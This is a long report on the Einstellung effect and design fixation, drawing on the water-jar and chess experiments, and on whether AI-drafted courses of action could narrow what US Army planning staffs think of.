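# Design Fixation and the Einstellung Effect as Precedents for Fixation on AI-Drafted Military Plans

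## The two effects and the planning task they are applied to

In both the Einstellung effect and design fixation, a solution that people already have can keep them from finding a different one. Psychologists have studied the Einstellung effect since the 1940s, mostly with puzzles and chess positions. Engineering design researchers began studying design fixation around 1990 by showing designers a worked example and then looking at what they drew. Hardly any of this research was about military staffs, and most of it is older than generative AI. It is relevant to military planning now because an AI system can write a whole plan of operations, which a staff can read before sketching its own.

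The Einstellung effect, named after a German word for an attitude or a setting, is the failure to find a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind first. Psychologists also call it mental set. For example, an office worker looking for one name in a two-hundred-page report on her screen might scroll through it, even though she used the search command on her email yesterday. Searching doesn't occur to her because scrolling came to mind first and works. Familiar methods usually do work, so nothing goes wrong that would prompt people to look for a better one. In the water-jar experiments that made the effect famous, people kept measuring out water by a long method they had just practiced when a short one would have worked.

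Design fixation is adherence to a limited set of ideas in design work, and researchers usually measure it after designers have seen an example. For example, a father planning a birthday party asks a neighbor what she did last year, and she describes a pirate treasure hunt. He then comes up with three ideas, all variations on the neighbor's: treasure hunts in a jungle, in space and with dinosaurs. The first study of the effect in engineers found that they borrowed from the example in the same way and even copied its faults.

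The two effects differ in where the first solution comes from. In the Einstellung effect, it comes from the solver's own experience, whether years of it or only the last ten minutes. In design fixation, someone else supplies it along with the problem. Researchers also measure the effects differently. An Einstellung puzzle has a better answer that the experimenter knows in advance, so the measure is whether the participant finds it. A design task has no such answer, so researchers count the ideas people produce, the different kinds of idea, and the parts of the example that reappear, then compare these counts with those of people who never saw the example. Anchoring, a better-known bias, shifts estimates toward a number already seen, so a planner who has just read "six hours" might guess that a river crossing will take about seven. In the Einstellung effect and design fixation, people instead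 miss a whole alternative.

Design fixation looks like the closer match, because an AI-written plan gives officers a solution they did not devise. But the Einstellung effect may also play a part. Officers spend years practicing standard forms of maneuver, and a draft built from the same doctrine may look to them like what they would have done anyway. Habit and example would then favor the same plan, and an observer would struggle to tell which was influencing the officers.

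### How an Army staff arrives at a plan

The US Army plans by a seven-step procedure called the military decision-making process. Field Manual 5-0 sets out this procedure, along with formats for orders and other routine references, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, which described an earlier edition. The process centers on courses of action, or COAs, each of which is one complete way the force could accomplish its mission. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staffs, lists the steps as receipt of the mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis in a wargame, COA comparison, COA approval, and production of orders.

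In mission analysis, the staff defines its problem before it develops a plan. It works out what its headquarters has told it to do, what other tasks that implies, what the ground and the enemy look like, and what it is short of. By the end it has a problem statement, a first estimate of the risks and a set of criteria for judging its options later. The U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk* argues that these three products hold almost the same content in different formats.

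Planners develop plans in the next step. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* describes this step in the Marine Corps' closely related process. Planners start from the commander's intent and guidance, compare the combat power of the two sides, and consider which forms of maneuver and kinds of deception are available. They then take a rough version of each COA to the commander before refining it. The rough version already includes a task organization (which units work for whom), a graphic, and a narrative that explains how the operation unfolds.

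In the wargame, the staff plays each COA against what the enemy might do. It then compares the COAs on the criteria from mission analysis, often in a weighted matrix, and the commander approves one. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on division planning in large-scale combat, Harrell (2026) reports that divisions often try to develop and wargame COAs in a single meeting, and that this fails because COAs must be finished before they can be wargamed. In some exercises, a concept went straight from development to targeting without a wargame.

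Planners are short of time throughout. A division's plans cell has nine authorized posts, and Harrell estimates that a properly manned cell needs about two days for the full process. He adds that doing it daily isn't realistic, "especially for multiple courses of action." Planners would most welcome a ready-made COA under these conditions.

Before a COA goes forward it has to pass five tests. Lance Brender, a retired major who has taught the process, lists them as the Army's doctrinal screening criteria in *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025). The Marine Corps uses the same five, and its one-line definitions come to this:

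| Test | What the COA has to do |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources at hand |
| Acceptable | Be worth its cost |
| Suitable | Accomplish the task and the purpose behind it |
| Distinguishable | Differ from the other COAs |
| Complete | Address all the tasks |

A staff can apply four of these tests to a single plan. The fifth, distinguishability, applies only to a set of COAs because it compares them with one another. Fixation threatens distinguishability most directly, because a staff could write three COAs that are each feasible, acceptable, suitable and complete but are really one COA with the units moved about.

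Brender reports that planners often struggle with distinguishability. He recommends that, before writing any plan, the staff list more than one general way to counter each serious risk to the mission. For example, artillery can suppress enemy air defense, or a deception can draw the enemy's attention elsewhere. Each counter leads to a different COA, and the staff can then compare the COAs numerically. In his example, suppression gives sixty minutes without enemy fire and deception gives thirty. Planners who find only one counter have "painted themselves into a corner" before COA development starts.

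The later steps offer limited help with that. A wargame can expose a weak course of action and force changes to it, and the comparison can rank the existing options, but neither step is meant to produce a new kind of plan. If nobody thought of the deception in step three, the commander will most likely not see it in step six.

The loss also extends to the plans that the commander rejects. Brender writes that doctrine has staffs produce three COAs, and that the two rejected ones still have uses. They can become branch plans, which the force turns to if circumstances change, or deception plans, which the enemy finds believable because they could have worked. Near-copies of the chosen plan would serve poorly for either purpose.

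Many staffs fall short of this standard without help from AI. Brender describes them as accustomed to producing one directed COA, the one the commander wanted anyway, "with two throwaways." This is an instructor's impression, without a count, but it affects what an AI draft should be compared with. If a staff would otherwise have explored three real options, an AI draft could narrow its thinking a good deal. If the staff would only have written up the commander's idea and padded it out, there is less to lose, and a draft that departs from that idea might even add something. Harrell prefers that one cell hand its plan to another, because newcomers notice refinements that the first team misses "after days of admiring the same problem." Neither man is writing about psychology or ran an experiment, but both describe staffs that have trouble getting away from a plan they already have.

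### What an AI system drafts, and when

AI can be used at more than one step of this process, and its output depends on the step. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College that used AI for mission analysis. Fourteen students did the analysis in the usual way and took about five hours. Two others built a set of AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and had a parallel briefing in two hours, including one hour to set up the agents. One agent read the whole scenario and the doctrine, and listed tasks, constraints, assumptions and shortfalls. A second analyzed the terrain and the enemy. The third combined their output into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and proposed criteria for evaluating COAs.

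In this report, an AI draft is a complete COA that an AI system writes and the staff sees before developing its own. The agents' work doesn't meet that definition because they described the problem without proposing a solution. Their work could still influence the staff's plans, since a problem statement that emphasizes enemy artillery encourages plans about enemy artillery, and the proposed criteria settle early what will count as a good plan. But that influence comes from how the problem is framed, while the fixation experiments study the effect of seeing a finished solution.

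Systems built for the next step, COA development, produce finished answers. In 2024 the US government asked small businesses for ways to automate COA development at battalion level, and Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, tested whether a commercial product could do it. They adapted Palantir's AIP platform, fine-tuned a model on operational manuals and other military documents, and tested the system on tactical scenarios written by senior military professionals. It showed promise in generating effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misread data and gave inconsistent outputs, and its most notable weakness was graphics. An earlier experimental system, COA-GPT, also works from excerpts of doctrine. According to *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning by language models, COA-GPT's developers judged its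 COAs by the outcomes of simulated engagements and did not check them for doctrinal correctness.

Of the three parts of a COA, these systems handle the narrative best and the graphic worst. Weist and Kepley found the same gap when their agents could describe an obstacle overlay in words but could not draw it. They used GPT-4.1-class models, which newer models have long surpassed, so the gap may well have narrowed. Where it persists, the staff receives a draft as several pages of orderly text, and the officer who has to turn it into a map becomes very familiar with a plan they did not write.

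A purpose-built tool fits naturally at the start of COA development, after mission analysis and before any COA has been drafted. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, would introduce AI earlier. Their proposed system would use a language model to interpret the operational plan during mission analysis and other AI methods to support each later stage up to the decision. They also note that secrecy makes it hard to know how mature existing systems are.

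General-purpose chatbots place even fewer limits on when an officer can request a COA. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Defense Department opened ChatGPT Mil on its GenAI.mil platform on August 31, 2026, for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Real war plans are mostly classified and would stay out of the system, but much training and exercise material could be entered. An officer with access could paste in an unclassified exercise order within minutes of receiving it and ask for a full COA before mission analysis has begun, and no procedure built into a planning tool would prevent this.

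Such help can also provide many options instead of a single early draft. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) presents a system that searches for many alternatives and evaluates them by simulation. It is meant for the execution phase, when the fighting has started and a commander needs options quickly. The paper leaves open how best to group the results for a decision-maker and how that person and the system should interact. Sellers also promise quantity. An advertisement for Scale AI's e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* cites results from the Thunderforge project at the US commands for the Pacific and for Europe. The 36 percent is the seller's own figure. The "more" in the title could mean more kinds of plan or more versions of one kind, a distinction that the father with his list of treasure hunts failed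 to make.

Research on language models in military planning has mostly studied the models rather than their effect on the officers who read their drafts. *MA-Bench* describes a field focused on how models behave, for instance whether they escalate in simulated crises, and sets out to measure how competent they are. A draft could do well by either standard and still affect its readers.

Suppose a battalion has to get past enemy air defenses, and its officers start by reading a complete, sound draft plan that suppresses those defenses with artillery. The staff still owes the commander two more courses of action (COAs). It could produce both by moving the guns and changing the timing, or it could think of a different approach, such as deception. The question is whether seeing a complete draft early changes which other plans the staff thinks of.

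## How repeated success with one method hides a simpler one

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiments on the Einstellung effect in 1942. They required only addition and subtraction. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, traces the idea to unpublished work by two researchers in Berlin in the 1920s and reports that Luchins went on to test thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling.

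### The water jars

Participants imagine measuring out a target amount of water with three unmarked jars and an unlimited supply. In the first problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, pours from it to fill A, leaving 106 units in B, and then fills C from B twice, leaving 100. The method is B − A − 2C.

Four more practice problems follow. The numbers change each time (the second problem has jars of 14, 163 and 25 and a target of 99), but the same formula always works. Sovansky and Ohlsson (2016) reprint the whole list in *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set*.

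The problems then change without any announcement. The sixth is a two-solution problem, meaning that both the familiar method and a better one solve it. Its jars hold 23, 49 and 3, and the target is 20. The long method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but the solver could also just fill A and pour off C. The seventh is another two-solution problem. The eighth is a one-solution problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. Here the long method gives 42, and only A − C works. The list ends with two more two-solution problems.

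| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Two-solution | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One-solution | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report that over 80 percent of participants kept to the long method on the two-solution problems, and 64 percent failed the one-solution problem. In Luchins's baseline group, which skipped the practice and began with the two-solution problems, only 5 percent failed the one-solution problem. Bilalić and colleagues take both failure rates from a 1959 book by Luchins and Edith Luchins. According to Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, some of those who failed gave up and said that the problem was impossible.

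### Harmless habit or blindness

The 80 percent figure alone is little evidence of a failing, because the long method gives the right answer to a two-solution problem. Shulman pointed out that someone who has learned the long method can apply it in a few seconds, and would probably lose time by stopping to look for a shorter one. Similarly, the office worker who scrolls to a name on page four loses little time.

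In *Reconstructing the Einstellung effect*, Binz and Schulz (2021) take this defense further. They reanalyzed Luchins's data and built a model of a solver who is short of time but sensible. This solver prefers solutions that take little physical effort, avoids heavy mental work, and learns from earlier problems which method tends to succeed. The model reproduced the pattern of Luchins's results only when it included all of these features. They conclude that staying with a known method can be a reasonable way to save effort.

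The one-solution problem tests whether the habit is harmless. The long method gives 42, which the solver can see is wrong, so persisting with it no longer saves effort. Nearly everyone in the baseline group solved the problem, so it isn't hard. If the practiced participants had only been saving effort, they should have dropped the long method once it failed and then done about as well as the baseline group. They failed much more often, which means that practice had made an easy answer hard to find. This doesn't refute Binz and Schulz, since a policy can save effort on average and still fail badly in one case.

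In *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020) had people think aloud while they worked on water-jar problems. Those who showed the effect noticed that the old method had stopped working on the final problem, but they kept trying variations of it. "Blindness" may therefore be the wrong word, since they were searching, but only close to the method they knew. A staff whose artillery plan falls short might similarly move the guns and change the timing.

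Some people also see the better method but don't use it. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn (2022), in *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, taught 67 undergraduates to click two squares and then a triangle. On half of the later trials, the triangle was visible from the start, and clicking it immediately counted as correct. An eye tracker showed that participants looked at the triangle's position more often when it was visible, yet 89.6 percent still clicked through the whole sequence on most of those trials. Half of the group then watched a video of someone taking the shortcut, and 29.4 percent of these viewers still didn't adopt it.

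Pope-Caldwell and Washburn conclude that people see the shortcut but don't try it. They also note that some of Luchins's participants told him, after he showed them the short method, "You did not teach us that method." These participants seem to have thought the task required the method they had been taught. In the clicking task, however, the full sequence worked on every trial and the shortcut on only half, so nobody had to give up the habit to succeed. The study had no equivalent of the one-solution problem. Its results show how strongly people can prefer a method that works, but they don't explain why people fail once it stops working.

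### How well the result holds up

Researchers have repeated Luchins's experiment many times. Bilalić and colleagues list seven successful repetitions, and they and others have built chess versions of the task. But the size of the effect varies widely, and the 64 percent failure rate is at the high end.

Sovansky and Ohlsson gave the original list to 67 students and compared those with the highest and lowest scores on tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Of the high scorers, 41 percent failed the one-solution problem, as did 32 percent of the low scorers, a difference that could easily be chance. On every other problem, at least 82 percent of each group succeeded. Success therefore clearly dropped on the one-solution problem, but only by about half to two-thirds as much as Luchins found. In another modern version, reported in *Increased Practice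 with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009), nobody failed the one-solution problem after five practice problems.

People can also find the short method unaided if they get enough chances. Luchins gave only two problems that either method could solve before the one that required the short method. In *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022) gave fifty problems in a row that either method could solve, using a version with five jars. Of the 46 students in the analysis, 67 percent found the better method before the end, although the old one always worked. The true share was a little higher, because the researchers had excluded nine students who found it on the first of the fifty. The other 15 students in the analysis solved all fifty problems the long way. They initially looked over the jars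 in the same way as the other students, but their gaze narrowed to the jars used in the long method as they solved more problems.

In 1995 Hecht and Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders, who handle liquids all day, were worse than other people at judging how water lies in a tilted glass. Some psychologists took this as evidence that long experience makes people rigid. But a study two years later found the opposite, and Tenney and colleagues (2026) failed to reproduce the original finding with 407 adults in Germany. These later studies don't undermine the water-jar result, which concerns a few minutes of practice on the same kind of problem, but they are a reason not to conclude from it that experienced people generally think less flexibly.

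### More practice and less time

Luchins believed that the amount of practice hardly mattered: after one practice problem, he wrote, further ones made no difference to whether people kept to the long method. He gave no systematic evidence, and Crooks and McNeil tested the claim. They gave 81 undergraduates 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems before the usual test problems, having first excluded 16 people who had heard of the water jars. The percentages in each group who succeeded were:

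| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both of the first two-solution problems | 76 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Solved the one-solution problem | 95 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 43 |
| Short method on both of the last two-solution problems | 95 | 89 | 73 | 60 | 38 | 29 |

Luchins was partly right. People came to prefer the familiar method almost at once, but they had trouble finding the alternative when they needed it only after long repetition. On problems that both methods could solve, most people did not use the short method after a single practice problem, and almost no one used it after ten. On the problem that only the short method could solve, nearly everyone succeeded after ten or fewer practice problems, but more than half failed after forty.

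The last row suggests that one failure doesn't break the habit in people who have practiced a lot. After forty practice problems, only 29 percent used the short method on both of the final problems, even though they had just met a problem that the long method couldn't solve. Luchins saw something similar in a group of college freshmen. Shulman reports that they used the long method in 77 percent of their solutions to the first two-solution problems, and still in more than 60 percent after the one-solution problem.

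The groups in Crooks and McNeil's experiment were small. Judging by the percentages, only nine people did exactly one practice problem and fourteen did forty, so the figure for each group is rough, though the overall decline was statistically strong. Fatigue could also have contributed, since forty problems take longer than one. Crooks and McNeil think its effect was minor, because the difference in time was never more than half an hour and people were faster on the fortieth problem than on the first.

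Crooks and McNeil also tested whether extended practice helps people notice alternatives again. Some psychologists argue that it should, because a method eventually becomes automatic and frees attention for other things. Crooks and McNeil found no such effect within forty problems, but they allow that it might appear with more practice.

Time pressure makes people more likely to stick with the old method. Luchins found this, and Shulman describes a 1950 experiment by the psychologist Milton Rokeach in which people who had less time to think before writing an answer were more rigid. In *The Effects of Perceptual Cues and Extrinsic Motivation on Creative Problem Solving*, Malter (1998) replaced the jars with unmarked vials of flu vaccine and told 104 students that they worked at a campus clinic. Some had the standard two and a half minutes for each problem and others had one minute. With one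 minute, the set effect across the test problems was 54 percent. With the full time but a limited supply of vaccine, it fell to 32 percent, and adding scale drawings of the vials lowered it to 17 percent. When time was short and the supply unlimited, the same drawings raised the effect to 62 percent.

The limited supply gave people a reason to care about waste, which answers Shulman's complaint that the long method takes almost no extra effort. But Malter also told these students that there would be exactly enough vaccine if they used the most economical solutions. This strongly hinted that economical solutions existed, and the hint may have had as much effect as the shortage.

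### The warning "Don't be blind"

Luchins also tried a blunter hint, telling some participants "Don't be blind." More than half of them then found the short method, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), a short account of the 1942 study. Without a warning, fewer than one in five had used it. Many people still kept to the old method after the hint.

At the start of a 1950 paper, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, Abraham and Edith Luchins wrote that their attempts to prevent or weaken the set had on the whole been quite ineffective. In that paper they tried giving people real jars and real water, but Shulman reports that this didn't help much either. The Luchinses suspected that participants were applying habits from school arithmetic.

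People who hear an experimenter say "Don't be blind" can infer that there is something to see and that the experimenter knows what it is. A commander who tells a staff to keep an open mind conveys less, because nobody in the room knows whether a better plan exists. The same doubt applies to the warnings that design researchers later gave engineers. Luchins's figure probably shows what a warning can do when the listener has good reason to believe it.

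### A planning tool that has worked before

Suppose a battalion staff has used the same AI tool in a dozen exercises. Each time, the tool proposed suppressing the enemy's air defenses with artillery, and the plan worked. These exercises correspond to the practice problems. In the next exercise, artillery would work again, but a deception would get the battalion through more easily, which makes it a two-solution problem. In the exercise after that, the enemy's launchers are out of artillery range, and only the deception would work.

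The water-jar results suggest that the staff would stay with artillery in the first of these two exercises, and its officers could fairly say that they had saved time. In the second, they might spend hours trying to repair the artillery plan, by moving the guns forward or asking for longer-range ones, before anyone thought of deceiving the enemy. We can't tell from the experiments how likely this is, since failure rates after five practice problems ranged from zero to 64 percent, depending on the study. But the experiments do suggest that the risk grows with more successes and less time, and the divisions Harrell describes are always short of time.

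The staff would also lack the clear sign of failure that helped Luchins's participants, who could see that the familiar method gave 42 when the answer had to be 25. A plan that can't work looks much like one that can until someone tests it, and Harrell found that some exercises skipped the wargame. Officers could assume that the familiar method works on a problem only the simpler one solves, and not find out until the operation began.

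The parallel is imperfect, however, because Luchins's participants worked out the long method themselves and then used it repeatedly, while officers who accept a tool's plans practice asking the tool and approving its answer. If the plans are all much alike, for example because they all rely on artillery, the officers may well come to think of artillery first. If the plans vary, they may learn to trust the tool without becoming attached to any particular kind of plan. Too much trust would also be a problem, but the water-jar experiments aren't evidence for it. Anyone applying Luchins's findings to a real staff would first have to check how similar the tool's past plans were.

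The precedent is weaker still for a staff using such a tool for the first time. The nearest comparison is the group in Crooks and McNeil's experiment that did one practice problem. Most of them preferred the long method afterward, but eight of the nine still solved the one-solution problem. Even this comparison is loose, because those students had practiced on a different problem, whereas an AI draft is a finished answer to the problem the staff is about to work on.

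## How a first idea directs experts' attention

Luchins's participants had practiced their method for only a few minutes, but officers have trained for years. That training could either deepen a habit or help them see past it. Chess players are a good group for testing this because they too have spent years learning standard patterns, and their official ratings, based on their results against one another, measure their skill precisely.

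Bilalić and colleagues describe experiments in which the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma adapted Luchins's design to chess in 1990. Twelve players solved four practice problems with a smothered mate, a well-known way to checkmate the king. The next problem had the same solution but also two shorter ones, and ten of the twelve players missed both. Half of the players then practiced one of the shorter solutions, and the rest practiced the other. When they saw the three-solution problem again, they used the short solution they had just practiced and overlooked the other short one.

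In another experiment, Saariluoma gave six players problems that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They chose the better one 11 percent of the time. Six other players of similar strength saw nearly the same problems, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution failed, and they found the better solution 69 percent of the time.

These experiments left some doubt about the cause. In the smothered-mate problems, Saariluoma asked players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking further. He also didn't check whether players who missed the shorter mates could have found them when the familiar one wasn't available. Few of his players were very strong.

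### Two checkmates in one position

In a smothered mate, a player sacrifices the queen to draw an enemy piece onto the king's escape square, and a knight then gives checkmate. Young players all learn this trick, so Bilalić and colleagues needed no practice problems to make it familiar. Their two-solution problem was a position in which White can force a smothered mate in five moves or a less familiar checkmate in three. They asked players to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit.

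Players who missed the three-move mate then saw a one-solution problem. It was the same position with one black bishop on a different square, where it prevented the smothered mate but not the three-move mate. Weaker players saw only this version, which showed how hard the three-move mate was on its own. The percentages who found it were:

| Skill level | Standard deviations above average | Number of players | Smothered mate available | Smothered mate disabled |
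|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 6 | 100 | not tested |
| International Master | 5 | 6 | 50 | 100 |
| Master | 4 | 11 | 18 | 100 |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not tested | 63 |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not tested | 13 |
| Class C | 0 | 8 | not tested | 0 |

Every expert saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. If ratings follow a bell curve, fewer than one rated player in seven hundred is as strong as a Candidate Master, yet none of the Candidate Masters found the three-move mate. All of them found it once the bishop had moved, so it was within their ability.

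Comparing the experts with weaker players lets us measure the effect as a loss of skill. With the smothered mate available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it. Masters did about as well as Class B players, and Candidate Masters about as well as Class C players, who are average. In each pair, the experts rank three standard deviations above the players they matched, a gap at which the stronger player almost never loses a game.

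This measurement is rough. The 50 percent for International Masters means three people out of six, and Candidate Masters and Class C players both scored zero, so the test can't show how far apart those two groups are. But a second experiment with different positions had a similar result. Bilalić and colleagues showed 36 other experts four positions from ordinary kinds of play and asked for the best move. International Masters and Grandmasters together found it 92 percent of the time, Masters 69 percent and Candidate Masters 35 percent. When the familiar move was unavailable, Class A players found the best move 91 percent of the time, Class B players 66 percent and Class C players 47 percent. The familiar move again lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations.

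Other experts did not expect this. Bilalić and colleagues showed both checkmates to twelve strong players and asked them how many of their peers would find the shorter one. They guessed that 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters would, but only 18 percent of Masters and no Candidate Masters did. One of the twelve told the researchers, "You will have to find a harder problem than this." People who already know the better solution may find it hard to imagine missing it. A senior officer reviewing a staff's plan could make the same mistake by assuming that competent planners would have noticed any better one.

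### Where the players looked

The players said they had searched for a shorter mate, so their reports don't explain why they missed it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet therefore recorded the eye movements of another group of Candidate Masters. Their 2010 review of this work, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, reports that again nobody found the three-move mate while the smothered mate was available. These players also said they were searching for a shorter solution, but they looked mostly at the squares and pieces involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter one.

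A separate group saw only the one-solution problem. These players at first divided their attention about equally between the two sets of squares, then focused on the correct set shortly before announcing the answer.

Bilalić and McLeod's Scientific American article for general readers, *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, reports that the group with the two-solution problem had only five players. When the researchers told these players that the quick checkmate had been there, one said, "No, it is impossible," and insisted that he must have seen a different problem.

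Bilalić and colleagues explain these results as a loop. A player recognizes something familiar in the position, which brings to mind a schema, or stored knowledge about how to handle such positions. The player then pays attention to whatever matters for the solution the schema suggests and neglects the rest. Because most of what the player now sees fits that solution, it looks increasingly right, and the player has even less reason to look elsewhere.

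For example, a man whose car won't start remembers that the battery died last winter. He checks the battery and finds some corrosion, which convinces him that it is dead again, though the corrosion may have been there for years. He hasn't looked at the fuel gauge, which reads empty, but he believes he has checked the car.

The same process usually helps experts, who would lose much of their expertise if they searched every chess position without preconceptions. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an earlier experiment in which strong players looked more often than intermediate players at the pieces relevant to the best move. The difference appeared within the first five points where their eyes rested.

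The players may also have stopped searching too soon. In the first experiment, they had unlimited time, but after spotting the smothered mate they typically looked for a shorter one for only seven to ten seconds. When the smothered mate was no longer possible, Candidate Masters needed two minutes on average to find the three-move mate. Their work on the first problem probably caused some of that delay. In the later study, experts who had already tried the two-solution problem took 78 seconds to solve the other version, while similar players who had not tried it took 37. But even 37 seconds is far longer than most Candidate Masters had spent looking for an alternative.

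Bilalić and colleagues reject the idea that the better players tried harder, because those who found the shorter mate had searched no longer than those who missed it. This is a good argument about the difference between players, but it doesn't show that a Candidate Master would still have failed after another minute. That matters for any remedy, because extra time would help people who stop too early but might do little for people who keep looking in the same place.

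### Does looking elsewhere come first?

Eye movements alone don't show why people fail, because a player who can't find anything better might look back at the smothered mate simply to check it. Later experiments at least partly address this problem.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, recorded the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 unrated club players, whom they called novices. The players had up to three minutes to choose White's best move. In one position, a move in a corner of the board seemed to set up a familiar checkmate. A defending piece prevented the checkmate, but the move was still good. A better move was available in another part of the board.

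Eight experts and eight novices chose the familiar move, and both groups kept looking at that corner until they decided. The other nine experts found the best move, and their attention gradually shifted away from the corner, though they still glanced back at it briefly and often. Some of them later said they had been working out how the best move would help their attack there. Total time spent looking at a familiar idea can therefore exaggerate how stuck someone is.

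Players may also look elsewhere because they have already found something. Ninomiya and colleagues raised this objection to the chess studies. In their own study, students solved a long series of water-jar problems, so the researchers could examine the problems before a student first reported the better method. Students who later found it were already paying more attention to the other jars while they still used the old method. This suggests that wider attention comes before discovery, but the researchers didn't control where the students looked, so a trait such as curiosity could have produced both.

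The basic pattern has appeared in other eye-tracking work. *The mechanism of the Einstellung (set) effect* (Graf, 2022), a conference abstract, reports six experiments in which only the people who solved the problem managed to turn away from the familiar elements.

Pope-Caldwell and Washburn's clicking task, in which people looked at a shortcut without using it, is harder to reconcile with the loop. Of the 60 participants who mostly kept to the long sequence, 29 mentioned in a questionnaire that the triangle sometimes appeared early, so they had noticed what they needed for the shortcut but still mostly didn't take it.

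The difference may arise because finding the alternative takes more work in chess than in the clicking task. In the clicking task, the alternative was a shape on a screen, and one click would have tested it. In chess, a player still has to work out a three-move mate after looking at the right square, and neglecting that square would prevent the work from starting. An alternative military plan is more like the checkmate, since officers have to construct it from the terrain, the enemy and their own forces. But Pope-Caldwell and Washburn's result suggests that an officer could notice the opening for a deception and still not pursue it.

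### When the familiar move is a mistake

Sheridan and Reingold also used three positions in which the familiar move was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White. All 17 experts avoided it, as did most of the novices. Both groups looked early on at the corner of the board involved in the familiar move, then gradually looked at it less.

Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar move was a blunder, players who worked out its consequences could see that it failed, and so had a reason to look for another. They had no such reason when the move was good but not the best. In interviews afterward, two of the eight experts who had chosen the good move, and four of the eight novices, still believed that it led to checkmate. The others thought it improved White's position, although several of the experts weren't sure that it was the best move available.

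This result is less secure than it looks, because it compares only one position where the familiar move was good with three where it was bad, and any two chess positions differ in many ways. Every player also saw the position with the good move first, so some may have become warier of checkmates in the corner by the time they reached the positions with bad ones.

A familiar move can attract experts even when it is disastrous. In one of Bilalić and colleagues' positions, the familiar move led to a forced loss, but everyone noticed it first. A quarter of the International Masters and Grandmasters, a third of the Masters and 87 percent of the Candidate Masters failed to find the best move. When the familiar move was unavailable, half of the average players found the best move.

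The two studies' results may differ because the danger was easier to see in Sheridan and Reingold's. Their experts apparently noticed the problem as they checked the move, whereas many of Bilalić and colleagues' experts did not, even with five minutes to think. If so, a bad first idea is safe only when its faults show up in the checks people actually make. If a draft plan sent tanks across a lake, staff officers would probably notice and go back to the map. If it relied on a road that turns to mud after two days of rain, they might miss the problem and keep improving the timetable for that road.

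### What expertise changes

Skill helped in two ways in Bilalić and colleagues' experiments. In the four positions from ordinary play, International Masters and Grandmasters saw the best move immediately half of the time, and then had no weaker idea to overcome. Candidate Masters saw it immediately only 9 percent of the time. The strongest players were also better at overcoming a weaker first idea. In the three positions where some players saw the best move immediately, the strongest players later found it in 11 of the 12 cases where they had missed it at first, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

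Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise is the way to avoid inflexibility. Saariluoma's results are consistent with this, since the two players who escaped the first time were a master and a grandmaster. In Sheridan and Reingold's study, however, experts chose the good familiar move exactly as often as novices did, although they played better overall and about half of them found the best move. Expertise seems to make the better solution easier to find without making the familiar one less attractive.

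How much expertise people need to look past a familiar solution also depends on how hard the problem is. Bilalić and colleagues included a fifth, easier position in the second experiment, and every expert solved it even though a familiar solution was available. Some average players found the best move only after the researchers removed the familiar solution. On hard enough problems, even the strongest players failed.

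A third experiment tested twelve specialists in one line of play. They all knew a standard plan that involves advancing a certain pawn, and knew that it fails when a certain bishop stands one square away from its usual place. Bilalić and colleagues showed them a position with the bishop on that square, but with a knight also moved so that the plan worked again. Four of the five Grandmasters chose the plan, but none of the seven other players did. Most players mentioned it and dismissed it, because they had learned to reject it whenever they saw the bishop there.

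In this case the players' knowledge led them to rule out a good idea, whereas the smothered mate had led them to settle for a weaker one. Similarly, an officer who has learned that deception fails against an enemy with plenty of reconnaissance drones might reject a deception without further thought on a day when high winds have grounded the drones. Listing the deception as an option would not be enough, because someone would also have to reconsider the reason for rejecting it.

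These conclusions about Grandmasters are based on very few players. Six faced the smothered-mate problem, and five faced the problem with the bishop. All six succeeded, but the statistical curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to the results predicts only a 64 percent chance of success for an average Grandmaster, so the perfect score may be partly due to luck. The results for Masters and Candidate Masters are more reliable, because similar differences appeared in two experiments with different players.

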